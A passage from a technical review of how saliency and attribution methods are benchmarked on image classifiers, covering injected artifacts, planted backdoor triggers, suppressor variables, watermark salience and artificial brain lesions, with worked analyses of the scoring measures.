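The study also tested TCAV. For the hands, the concepts were the artifacts and six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A statistical test found a difference between the TCAV scores of spurious and normal networks when the concepts included the tag or the stripes, but not when they included the blur. With only the anatomical concepts, it found no difference for any artifact. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, but TCAV tests each concept separately, so there is little reason to expect the score for the wrist to reveal a tag.

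A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so users don't have to choose the concepts themselves. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the output for a test image. Influence functions estimate how the network's loss ℓ (its error) on a test image x_t would change if a training image x_i counted for more in training:

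I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i).

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Because H is very large for a deep network, Adebayo and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate the network and used that model to calculate the influences.

For a test image with a known artifact, more of the top-ranked training images contained the artifact with the spurious network than with the normal one. A user who noticed the tag in all of them could find the fault. But users may instead check whether the top-ranked images belong to the right class. All tagged training images are "pre-puberty", so the share in the right class also rises, and the spurious network looks more trustworthy than the normal one.

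*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) turns this into a benchmark with a known answer. The experimenters added a small corner pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels, then checked whether a ranking retrieved these images for a test image with the same pattern. The paper's new method retrieved nearly all of them. The test image contains the pattern, so this is again the easier task of tracing an artifact that the user has already selected.

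### Why a suspected artifact is easier to find

As with the timestamp in Zhou and colleagues' example, someone who suspects that the model relies on the tag can test for this without a saliency map. The experimenters did so to calculate the spurious score. A test with a known artifact therefore measures how well a saliency method does a task that a simpler and more reliable procedure can do.

A developer who doesn't already suspect an artifact first has to come across an image that contains it. If 1% of the images have a tag and the developer looks at 50 maps, the chance of seeing at least one tagged image is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The map must also be for the right class, because a map for "late puberty" need not mark a tag that raises the score for "pre-puberty". Finally, the developer has to recognise the highlighted tag as a fault. Maps mark many meaningless places, and the false-alarm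 scores suggest that these may include a tag the network ignores.

TCAV and influence functions have a similar limitation. A user of TCAV has to name the artifact and collect examples of it, and a user of influence functions has to pick a test image that contains it.

### What 200 people concluded

Unlike the 2020 user study, the new one included a group that judged a network without seeing maps. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a network for dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The table shows the median ratings.

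| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group of participants rejected the spurious network without a warning, and only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it when warned. The paper concludes that the other methods are ineffective when people use them, even if those people know what to look for.

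SmoothGrad can be judged less harshly from the medians. Participants who saw its maps rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one, with or without a warning, while those who saw no explanation rated it as high as the normal one or higher. The maps seem to have made participants somewhat doubtful of the spurious network, but not enough to reject it. The difference for TCAV was also one point in both groups. The warning lowered the ratings of both networks, bringing the spurious one down to 2, so participants may have rejected it as much from general caution as from a better diagnosis. Influence functions made no difference to the median. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and can hide large differences between participants.

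### Planted triggers

Security researchers study networks with a planted backdoor, or trojan. A small pattern, called the trigger, makes such a network output a class the attacker chose, whatever else the image shows. A saliency benchmark can use the trigger as an injected feature because its position is known and its effect is strong and measurable.

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven methods on 36 such networks. They drew a box around the most salient part of each map and measured its overlap with the trigger. They also replaced the pixels in the box with those of the original image and checked whether the network then classified the image correctly. Six of the seven methods failed to highlight the whole trigger.

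The two measures can rank methods very differently. For a ResNet-50 and a grey square of 20 × 20 pixels in the corner, Grad-CAM had the lowest overlap of the seven methods (0.16), but its boxes restored the correct class in 100% of the images. Guided backpropagation had an overlap of 0.50 but restored the correct class in only 67%. If a box contains the whole square and has an overlap of 0.16, it covers 2,500 pixels, about six times the area of the square. Restoring a box that large removes the trigger even though the map locates it only roughly.

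Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, scored the map itself instead of a box. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to respond to several triggers, including a smiley face that made it classify images as "bullfrog". The saliency test used only the patch triggers, which measured 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of the image. The patches worked on at least 85% of the images they were meant for, and the network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Casper and colleagues blurred the patches' edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border, a possible problem with BAM's pasted dogs.

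They compared the maps of 16 saliency methods for 100 images with a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. The score is the average distance between the map's values, which range from −1 to 1, and the mask:

D = (1/N) Σ |sᵢ − mᵢ|.

Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but most almost always lost to a blank map, which is 0 everywhere. Only occlusion, one of the oldest and simplest methods, regularly beat the blank map.

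### What losing to a blank map shows

Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image. A blank map is wrong by 1 on that 5% and correct everywhere else, so its distance is 0.05. The table compares the blank map with other maps.

| Map | Value on the trigger | Value elsewhere | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Bright trigger, faint surroundings | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| The same map, ten times darker | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
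| Almost black, no trigger visible | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

The second map clearly shows where the trigger is, but its distance is twice that of the blank map because small errors on 95% of the image add up to 0.095. Making the map darker nearly halves the distance without changing the order of the pixels. The last map contains no information about the trigger but scores better than both.

For a trigger that covers a share p of the image, the distance can also be written as

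D = p − (1/N) (Σ_in sᵢ − Σ_out |sᵢ|),

where the sums run over the pixels on and off the trigger. The blank map's distance is p. A map with no negative scores therefore beats it exactly when more than half of the map's total attribution lies on the trigger, the same threshold as in SMERF. The second map in the table has a share of only 32%, compared with 5% for random scores. With a patch that covers 8% of the image, the average pixel on the patch must score more than 11 times as high as the average pixel elsewhere.

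So the result shows that most of these methods put more of their total outside the trigger than on it, or gave many of the trigger's own pixels negative scores. As Casper and colleagues note, it doesn't show that a person would miss the trigger, because a map can suggest that a trigger matters without matching it exactly. They add that a blank map is still easy to beat, since marking a single pixel on the trigger and nothing else would do it. Both points are correct, because beating a blank map is trivial for a map with a few bright dots in the right place and very hard for one with faint noise everywhere.

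*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, a revised version of the paper, replaced the distance with the Pearson correlation between map and mask, which doesn't depend on a map's brightness. The second map in the table has a correlation of 1. A blank map has no defined correlation, so it can no longer serve as a baseline. On a ResNet-50 and a VGG19, occlusion was now the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the gradient and LIME, were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The earlier advantage of most methods over the edge detector seems to have depended on the measure, perhaps because the distance penalises an edge map for being bright all over the image.

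Occlusion still did well under the new measure, but patches of this kind suit it because they are compact and covering one removes the only reason for the answer "bullfrog". Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, large ones and sets of features that work together. They also note that a saliency method can reveal a trigger only in an image that contains one, and that a simple analysis of the data could then find it too. The rest of their paper therefore tests methods that try to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the network.

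### A stricter benchmark with triggers

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) sets out four criteria for a benchmark. The network must stay the same during the test, which rules out retraining. The images must stay within the training distribution. There must be a ground truth to check a map against, and the measure must respond to small changes in the map. Yang and colleagues score their own benchmark, BackX, at 3.5 out of 4, and no earlier benchmark above 3.

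BackX tests a saliency map by adding a trigger to an image, then replacing the pixels the map scores highest with those from the clean version. The trigger is either a half-transparent watermark or a change that people can't see. If the map is right, the network should return to its original output. BackX measures the share of images that still produce the attacker's class, the share of the trigger's pixels that the map found, and the change in the logits.

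For the last measure, suppose the trigger raises the logit of the attacker's class from 2 to 10 and lowers that of the true class from 9 to 5. After the replacement, the attacker's logit is 4 and the true class's is 8. A quarter of the trigger's effect on the attacker's class remains, (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25, and the true class has recovered three quarters of its loss, (8 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0.75. The combined score is 0.75² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125, while a perfect recovery scores 2. Using both classes guards against a method that suppresses the attacker's class without restoring the true one. But the squares also reward overshooting, so the score could exceed 2 if the attacker's logit fell below its original value.

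In both BackX and Lin and colleagues' older test, the two versions of an image are identical outside the trigger, so any difference in the output must come from the trigger. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between the benchmarks when they criticise the older test for not guaranteeing that only the trigger changed the prediction. BackX more clearly improves the measurement, because it replaces individual pixels instead of a whole box, so a coarse map no longer benefits from covering a large area.

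### The ranking and its conditions

Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs. Methods based on the gradient or on integrating it generally outperformed Grad-CAM and the related FullGrad. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration-based methods did best on the traffic signs. The integration-based methods also gave more stable results across datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients, were best at locating important pixels. Guided Grad-CAM did much better than Grad-CAM, although it had failed the weight randomisation test.

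All nine methods were better at lowering the score of the attacker's class than at restoring the true class. More visible triggers were not easier to locate, which agrees with most of Zhou and colleagues' results on visibility.

Yang and colleagues used BackX both to choose the best settings for each family of methods and to rank the methods. Taking absolute values improved the gradient-based methods but not always the others. Grad-CAM worked better when it explained probabilities, and Integrated Gradients when it explained logits. Choosing settings for each family is fairer than using one setting that suits only some of them, but choosing them with the same benchmark may make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Yang and colleagues also left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP, citing the computation they require and doubts about their reliability, so the ranking can't be used to check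 occlusion's success in the test by Casper and colleagues.

BackX also keeps some of the assumptions of earlier benchmarks. An image with half of its watermark removed may be unlike any training image. Yang and colleagues prove that such images stay within the distribution if the trigger is a smaller change than the network tolerates in ordinary images, but they acknowledge that some shift remains. Measuring the share of trigger pixels that a saliency map finds avoids this problem because it requires no altered images, but it assumes that the network uses the whole trigger. If the network uses only one letter of a watermark, a correct map will omit the other letters and score lower.

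The trigger must also be robust. With the invisible triggers on ImageNet, replacing pixels at random was enough to restore the original output, so any map would have seemed to work. Yang and colleagues excluded that combination.

### Vision transformers and triggers without a place

Much of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers use a mechanism called attention, which lets each patch of the image draw on information from any other. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks of both kinds and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored best on convolutional networks and most transformers when maps were compared with boxes around the objects, but tests with finer masks showed that these scores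 were mostly due to the leniency of the boxes. Attention rollout, which traces the flow of attention through the layers, gave stable maps that located objects poorly.

Nishankar and colleagues injected no features, and their masks mark only where the object is. Their results are good evidence that a ranking of saliency methods can change with the architecture, but they can't show which methods find the features a transformer uses.

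*DetectViT* (2026) describes faint backdoor triggers in transformers that work through the combined effect of many weak patches across the image. This is a problem for any benchmark that uses a mask, because the correct mask would cover nearly the whole image and almost any map would match it. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) uses a known trigger to find a direction in the network's activations that represents it, much as TCAV does for a concept, and shows that changing the activations along this direction strengthens or weakens the backdoor. Fixed patches and faint, spread-out triggers behaved differently from layer to layer, so a method that finds one may miss the other.

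Security researchers also use saliency methods to detect backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes detectors that rely on trojaned networks giving the trigger disproportionate importance. Such a detector needs a map that marks the trigger when the network uses it and leaves a similar-looking pattern unmarked when the network doesn't use it. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests the second requirement by adding a bright pixel as a distractor to the corner of test images from one class. The mask comparisons of Casper and colleagues and the recovery test in BackX cover only the first requirement, because they score each map on a network that responds to the trigger.

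## 2022 to 2026: correlated backgrounds and visually striking features

Zhou and colleagues made the pixels around the injected feature independent of the label, so that a network could succeed only by using the feature. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) criticise most benchmarks for removing the correlations between object and background found in real images. For example, the same light falls on an object and on its surroundings. The surroundings may contain no information about what the object is, but a network can use them to correct for the lighting and recognise the object more reliably.

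### A pixel that helps without predicting the label

A suppressor variable is a feature that does not predict the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in a feature that does. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two inputs, which could be two pixels:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

Here s is the signal that determines the label, and d is noise unrelated to it. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map marks both pixels equally, although x₂ contains only noise. The twelve values without label information in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data correspond to x₂.

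Suppose s is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, both classes are equally common, and d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Pixels available | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| x₂ only | 50% |
| x₁ only | 84% |
| Both | 100% |

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that x₂ depends on the label once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 0.4, the signal could be +1 with noise of −0.6, or −1 with noise of 1.4, and the value of x₂ distinguishes the two cases.

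This exposes a gap in the feature independence condition. If x₁ is the ground truth region and x₂ its surroundings, the condition holds and a network must use x₁ to beat chance, but it may also use x₂. For example, one of Zhou and colleagues' artifacts dims the centre of a photograph, and a network can detect the dimming more reliably by comparing the centre with the rest of the picture (x₂). Even with random labels, a correct saliency map would then mark some of the surroundings and receive a lower score.

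### Is it an error to mark the second pixel?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) compares two definitions of importance. Under the first, a feature is important if it influences the model's output. Any feature with a nonzero weight in a linear model does so, and a map should therefore mark x₂. Under the second, a feature is important only if it is statistically related to the label, so a map should leave x₂ blank. The paper argues for the second definition.

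The argument is strongest when people use a map to learn about the world. In an example from Gjølbye and colleagues, a model predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a measurement from an unaffected region to remove noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted could wrongly conclude that the disease involves both. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor has no effect on the outcome in the real world. It also warns that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, does not prove that the model bases its predictions on that attribute, because the model may be removing the attribute's influence from other inputs.

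A developer who wants to know how the model can fail needs the other definition. If the sensor that measures x₂ breaks and always returns zero, the model's output becomes s + d, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. A map that left x₂ blank would not show this risk. A saliency method is supposed to score each pixel's importance to the model's output, so marking x₂ is correct, but it is a mistake to read the map as a list of features that predict the label.

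Methods based on "patterns" are designed to leave suppressors blank by replacing each pixel's weight with the covariance between that pixel and the model's output. In the example, this covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, applies the idea to complex models. It fits a simple model around one image, as LIME does, then computes the covariances over similar training images.

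This can introduce the opposite error. Suppose a third pixel x₃ also equals s, but the model gives it a weight of zero. Its covariance with the output is 1, so the map marks x₃ even though the model doesn't use it. A developer looking for spurious features could then wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature that only occurs alongside the ones it relies on.

### Tetrominoes on smooth noise

XAI-TRIS deliberately puts suppressors into images. Each 64 × 64-pixel image contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In each of the four tasks, the network has to distinguish two classes.

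| Task | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | the same shapes, but they scale the background's values instead of adding to them |
| Rigid | a T or an L at any position and in any of four rotations |
| XOR | both shapes in every image, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other |

In all but the multiplicative task, an image is a weighted sum of the shape a and the background η:

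x = αa + (1 − α)η.

Clark and colleagues used three kinds of background: white noise, correlated noise and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. In white noise, every pixel varies independently. They made the correlated noise by blurring white noise with a filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. As a result, a pixel just outside the tetromino has almost the same noise as a pixel just inside, and a network can subtract one from the other, as in the two-pixel example.

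They trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and adjusted α until average accuracy reached at least 80%. They compared 16 saliency methods with four baselines that use no model: the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the ground truth region covers both possible positions, like Zhou and colleagues' joint effective region.

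One of their measures is the attribution share, which Zhou and colleagues also used. Another is based on the earth mover's distance, which treats the map as a heap of sand and calculates how far, on average, the sand would have to move to cover the region evenly. They divide this average by the longest distance in the image, about 89 pixels, and subtract the result from 1. A map that has the right shape but lies 10 pixels to one side therefore scores 0.89, even though its attribution share could be zero if the shape is thin.

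In most cases, the methods scored lower on correlated backgrounds than on white noise. The drop was clearest for the attribution share in the rigid task. On correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all saliency methods in both the rigid and the XOR tasks. Results varied so much between tasks and networks that Clark and colleagues declined to name a best method. Two older pattern-based methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did best in the XOR task, where the positions of both shapes are fixed, but did worse when the shapes moved.

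Suppressors may not explain the whole drop, because α, the weight of the tetromino, also changed. In the rigid task, α was 0.575 on white noise and 0.375 on correlated noise. In the multiplicative task, it was 0.64 and 0.04. Only the XOR task used the same weight for both. A lower weight makes the background a larger part of the image, which could by itself draw attribution away from the shape.

The edge detector succeeds because the Laplace filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours. In heavily blurred noise, neighbouring pixels are almost equal, so the filter returns values near zero everywhere except at the edges of the tetromino. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rigid task because its shapes stand out strongly. The comparison still shows that a good score on such images doesn't require any information about the network.

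Some of the lower scores may not reflect errors by the developer's definition of importance. In the two-pixel example, a correct gradient map puts only 50% of its attribution on x₁. XAI-TRIS can't distinguish a map that marks background the network uses from one that marks background at random.

Gjølbye and colleagues later ran PatternLocal on three of these tasks. It clearly outperformed the other saliency methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, but on correlated backgrounds in the rigid task it was no better than the edge detectors. The researchers tuned every method's settings to match the ground truth on separate validation images. This makes the comparison fairer, but a developer trying to explain a network has no ground truth to tune on.

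### Watermarks that carry no information

Saliency methods may score well for the same reason an edge detector can. *Feature salience* tested this in February 2026 by training convolutional networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent white watermark near the top of the image. In the balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, so it didn't help identify the class. The last version had no watermarks.

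They measured accuracy as the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

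The networks trained on confounded images did much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had relied on it. Those trained on balanced images did about equally well whether or not the watermark predicted the class.

The researchers then made two versions of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five methods: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. They calculated the relative importance of the watermark (RIW), which is the average absolute attribution of a watermark pixel divided by the average over the whole image:

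RIW = (average |sᵢ| on the watermark) / (average |sᵢ| on the image).

A value of 2 means the watermark's pixels receive twice the average attribution. The table gives the mean RIW for cats. The values for watermarked dogs are slightly lower.

| Method | Confounded network, watermark | Balanced network, watermark | Network trained without watermarks, watermark | Balanced network, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
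| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| The image itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Every method marked the watermark, whether or not the watermark carried information about the class. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in RIW, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark appeared at random positions. The researchers conclude that attribution depends far more on how strongly a feature stands out in the image (its visual salience) than on how informative it is.

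### How much the network still matters

The figure of 2 to 3% understates the network's role because half of the pooled images have no watermark, and those images showed hardly any difference. For watermarked cats alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training explains about 19% of the variation for LRP-αβ and 11% for Integrated Gradients. If a developer compared one such map from a confounded network with one from a balanced network and guessed that the map with the higher RIW came from the confounded one, the guess would be right about 75% of the time with LRP-αβ and 69% with Integrated Gradients, which is better than chance but too unreliable for a diagnosis.

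The high values for networks trained without watermarks may also be partly correct. Those networks did worst on the confounded test images, where most dogs had a watermark, which suggests that the watermark pushed their output towards "cat". A feature absent from the training data can still affect a network's output, and a map of influence should then mark it. The balanced networks had learned to handle the watermark, and they also had the lowest RIW. The three kinds of network therefore rank roughly as one would expect if the methods measure influence, although the differences are small compared with the effect of the watermark's appearance. The researchers acknowledge that informativeness and novelty also contribute.

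### Bright pixels

To find out what makes a feature salient, the researchers inverted the encoding of the images, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures themselves didn't change, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less attribution than they gave the same area without it, as did Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more.

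The baseline explains much of this reversal. In the inverted encoding, a baseline of zero is a white image, and a white watermark hardly differs from it. A watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 differs from the baseline by 0.9 in the usual encoding but by only 0.1 in the inverted one. If the size of the gradient stays the same, the pixel's Integrated Gradients score shrinks to a ninth.

A second study changed the lightness of whole images, an artifact with no location. The researchers took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and separated each into hue, lightness and saturation. They adjusted the lightness values to average about 0.5, then darkened some images to an average of 0.33 and brightened others to 0.67. In the confounded version, half of the animals were dark and half of the vehicles were bright. In the balanced version, a quarter of each class was dark and a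 quarter bright. The confounded networks reached 96.8% on images like those in their training set but only 64.3% on balanced ones, so they had relied heavily on lightness.

The researchers measured how much of the attribution went to the lightness channel rather than to a region of the image. Four of the five methods gave lightness more attribution in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network was trained. But a confounded network should treat darkness as evidence for "animal" just as it treats brightness as evidence for "vehicle". Only deconvolution behaved as desired, giving lightness more attribution in both dark and bright images for the confounded networks and showing no noticeable difference for the others.

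These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and both variants of LRP combine the network's sensitivity with the input values, and Adebayo and colleagues had already found that maps made this way resemble the image. Deconvolution, like guided backpropagation, discards negative signals during the backward pass. The study used only simple convolutional networks with default settings, and it didn't include the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or occlusion, which might behave differently.

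### What this means for injected features

The watermark study shows how much a feature's appearance can raise its attribution share. The watermark covers 1,983 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so random scores would give it about 12% of the attribution. Integrated Gradients gives it 23% for the confounded network, which corresponds to an RIW of 1.89. That share doesn't establish that the method found the artifact, because Integrated Gradients also gives the watermark 21% for the balanced network, and the Laplace filter gives it 22% without using any network.

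This casts doubt on results from a single network, such as the comparisons between maps and trigger masks. It also offers another explanation for Zhou and colleagues' finding that SHAP's share grew with the size of the watermark's letters, since larger letters stand out more.

BAM's model contrast score is less sensitive to the dog's appearance, because it compares two models on the same images and the effect of appearance cancels out. BAM also includes a test with a dog that doesn't affect the model's output, which identifies methods that respond to appearance alone.

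Subtracting the balanced network's score from the confounded network's gives a similar control for watermarks. With Integrated Gradients, the watermark scored 0.89 above the image average in the confounded network and 0.72 above it in the balanced network, so about 80% of the apparent success remained when the watermark was uninformative. With LRP-αβ, about 70% remained. Some of what remained may reflect real use of the watermark as a suppressor, so the subtraction could remove too much.

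### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Injecting a feature without making it conspicuous is harder in medical images. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, drew artificial lesions on brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common with age. To get natural shapes, the researchers blurred random noise, kept the areas above a threshold and trimmed their edges. They sorted the shapes by compactness, 4πA/p², where A is the area and p the perimeter. A circle has a compactness of 1, a square 0.79, and a rectangle six times as long as it is wide 0.38. Regular lesions needed a compactness above 0.8, and irregular ones below 0.4.

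Each slice received three to five lesions of one type, and the network had to identify the type. Oliveira and colleagues softened the lesions' edges and multiplied the lesions with the scan, so the underlying tissue still affected their brightness. The surrounding tissue can then act as a suppressor, because it helps a network separate the lesion from the tissue beneath it. Oliveira and colleagues used two lesion types as the classes instead of "healthy" and "diseased" because a healthy scan has no region that a saliency map should mark.

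They fine-tuned VGG-16 networks pretrained on either ImageNet photographs or brain scans labelled by sex, and made maps with seven saliency methods. If an image's lesions covered n pixels, the map's score was the fraction of its n highest-scored pixels that fell on the lesions. Scores ranged from very good to very poor, even among correctly classified images. Among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain scans gave better maps than those pretrained on photographs.

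The maps usually missed some of the lesions, but this is only weak evidence that the maps were wrong. All the lesions in a slice are of the same type, so a network could classify the slice from one of them. It could also use only a lesion's edge, since the classes differ in shape. A correct map of such a network would score poorly because the ground-truth mask includes every pixel of every lesion. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing saliency methods, uses the same task and the same kind of mask.

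Feature salience may bias these scores upwards. The *Feature salience* paper names artificial lesions as an example, and calls for injected features that blend into the image more subtly and match its statistics. The soft edges help somewhat. In two scans that Gjølbye and colleagues show, both edge detectors fail to find the lesions, while PatternLocal's map fits them better than LIME's. But the lesions are also brighter than the tissue around them, and an edge detector is a poor test of whether brightness alone is enough to find them. Oliveira and colleagues compared the methods with edge detectors and an untrained network. Using the scan itself as a map, as XAI-TRIS does, would have been a useful addition.

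### Changing the label instead of the image

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, avoided conspicuous features by using about 45,000 unaltered brain scans and choosing what the network had to predict. One target was the volume of the caudate nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, after a correction meant to remove everything that could be predicted from other regions. This makes the caudate nucleus the ground truth region. For a harder test, they combined several such measurements into an "artificial disease" that affects separate regions. They also trained networks to predict the total amount of real white matter lesions, with a ground truth mask for each person.

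On brain scans, Grad-CAM often failed to find the right region, and LRP highlighted large areas outside it, even for simple targets. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. On ImageNet photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues attribute this reversal to differences between brain scans and photographs, such as the lack of sharply outlined objects in the brain. The ground truth may also be a factor, since nobody controlled what the networks used in the photographs. Grad-CAM's coarse maps also suit a large object better than a small brain structure.

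To confirm the ground truth, they removed the target region from the scans and found that the networks could then predict almost nothing. This shows that the region was necessary, but not that the networks didn't use the rest of the brain. In the two-pixel example, accuracy falls to chance without x₁, even though the model also relies on x₂. If a network used the brightness of surrounding tissue to correct its estimate, some of LRP's supposed false positives would be correct. This probably doesn't account for all of them, because SmoothGrad's maps of the same networks were concentrated in the target region.

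Haufe co-wrote XAI-TRIS, *Feature salience* and all three of these studies of saliency in brain scans. Their agreement about suppressors is therefore not independent confirmation, although the study by Siegel and colleagues uses a very different design.

### Small shapes on crowded backgrounds

A crowded background makes it harder for a method to succeed by marking whatever stands out. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed small geometric shapes on pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, which are so full of tiny figures and objects that an edge detector would mark the whole scene. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, which vary in colour, size, rotation and position. The benchmark is mainly for class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. Their coarse grids lower their scores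 because the shapes are small.

All classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds don't appear in training. Four networks, including the vision transformer Swin-Tiny and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, reached about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues infer that the networks' decisions depend only on the shape, so any attribution to the background is an error.

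The inference is sound for background that could only serve as a clue to the class, but not for background that helps the network identify the shape. An empty circle differs from a filled one because the scene is visible inside it. Painting those pixels in the circle's colour would change the correct class, so a network must use them. A mask that covers only the ring penalises a correct map for marking the interior, while a mask that includes the interior counts some background pixels as part of the shape.

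Pixels further away could matter too. The surrounding scene may help a network decide whether a small red circle is an added shape or a ball in the drawing. High accuracy shows only that the background rarely changes the answer. To measure its influence, an experimenter could place the same shape on a hundred backgrounds and record how much the logits vary.

The measure of agreement can also give a less accurate map a higher score. Domeniconi and colleagues use the cosine similarity between map and mask, which for a map of zeros and ones is the number of shared pixels divided by √(pixels in the map × pixels in the mask). Suppose a shape covers 100 pixels and the network recognises it from 10 pixels at its corners. A map that marks exactly those 10 scores 10/√(10 × 100) = 0.32, while a map that marks the whole shape and 100 pixels of irrelevant scenery scores 100/√(200 × 100) = 0.71.

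Domeniconi and colleagues use this similarity to judge evaluation measures that need no ground truth. One of these, Average Drop, keeps the marked part of the image and records how far the class probability falls. It gave a good score to a map with the value 0.5 at almost every pixel, and it had the lowest correlation with the ground truth scores. Their own measure, ARCC, combines the ROAD removal test with a reward for small maps and a check that the map is stable when the image is masked with it. ARCC had the highest correlation on the small shapes, but on the cartoon birds of Hesse and colleagues it did about as well as ROAD alone.

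ARCC rewards small maps, which may explain its lead, since a correct map of a small shape is itself small. This also affects the test of RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps from several layers to get finer detail. Multiplying values below 1 shrinks the marked area, which tends to raise ARCC even if the map becomes no more accurate. RefineCAM raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny.
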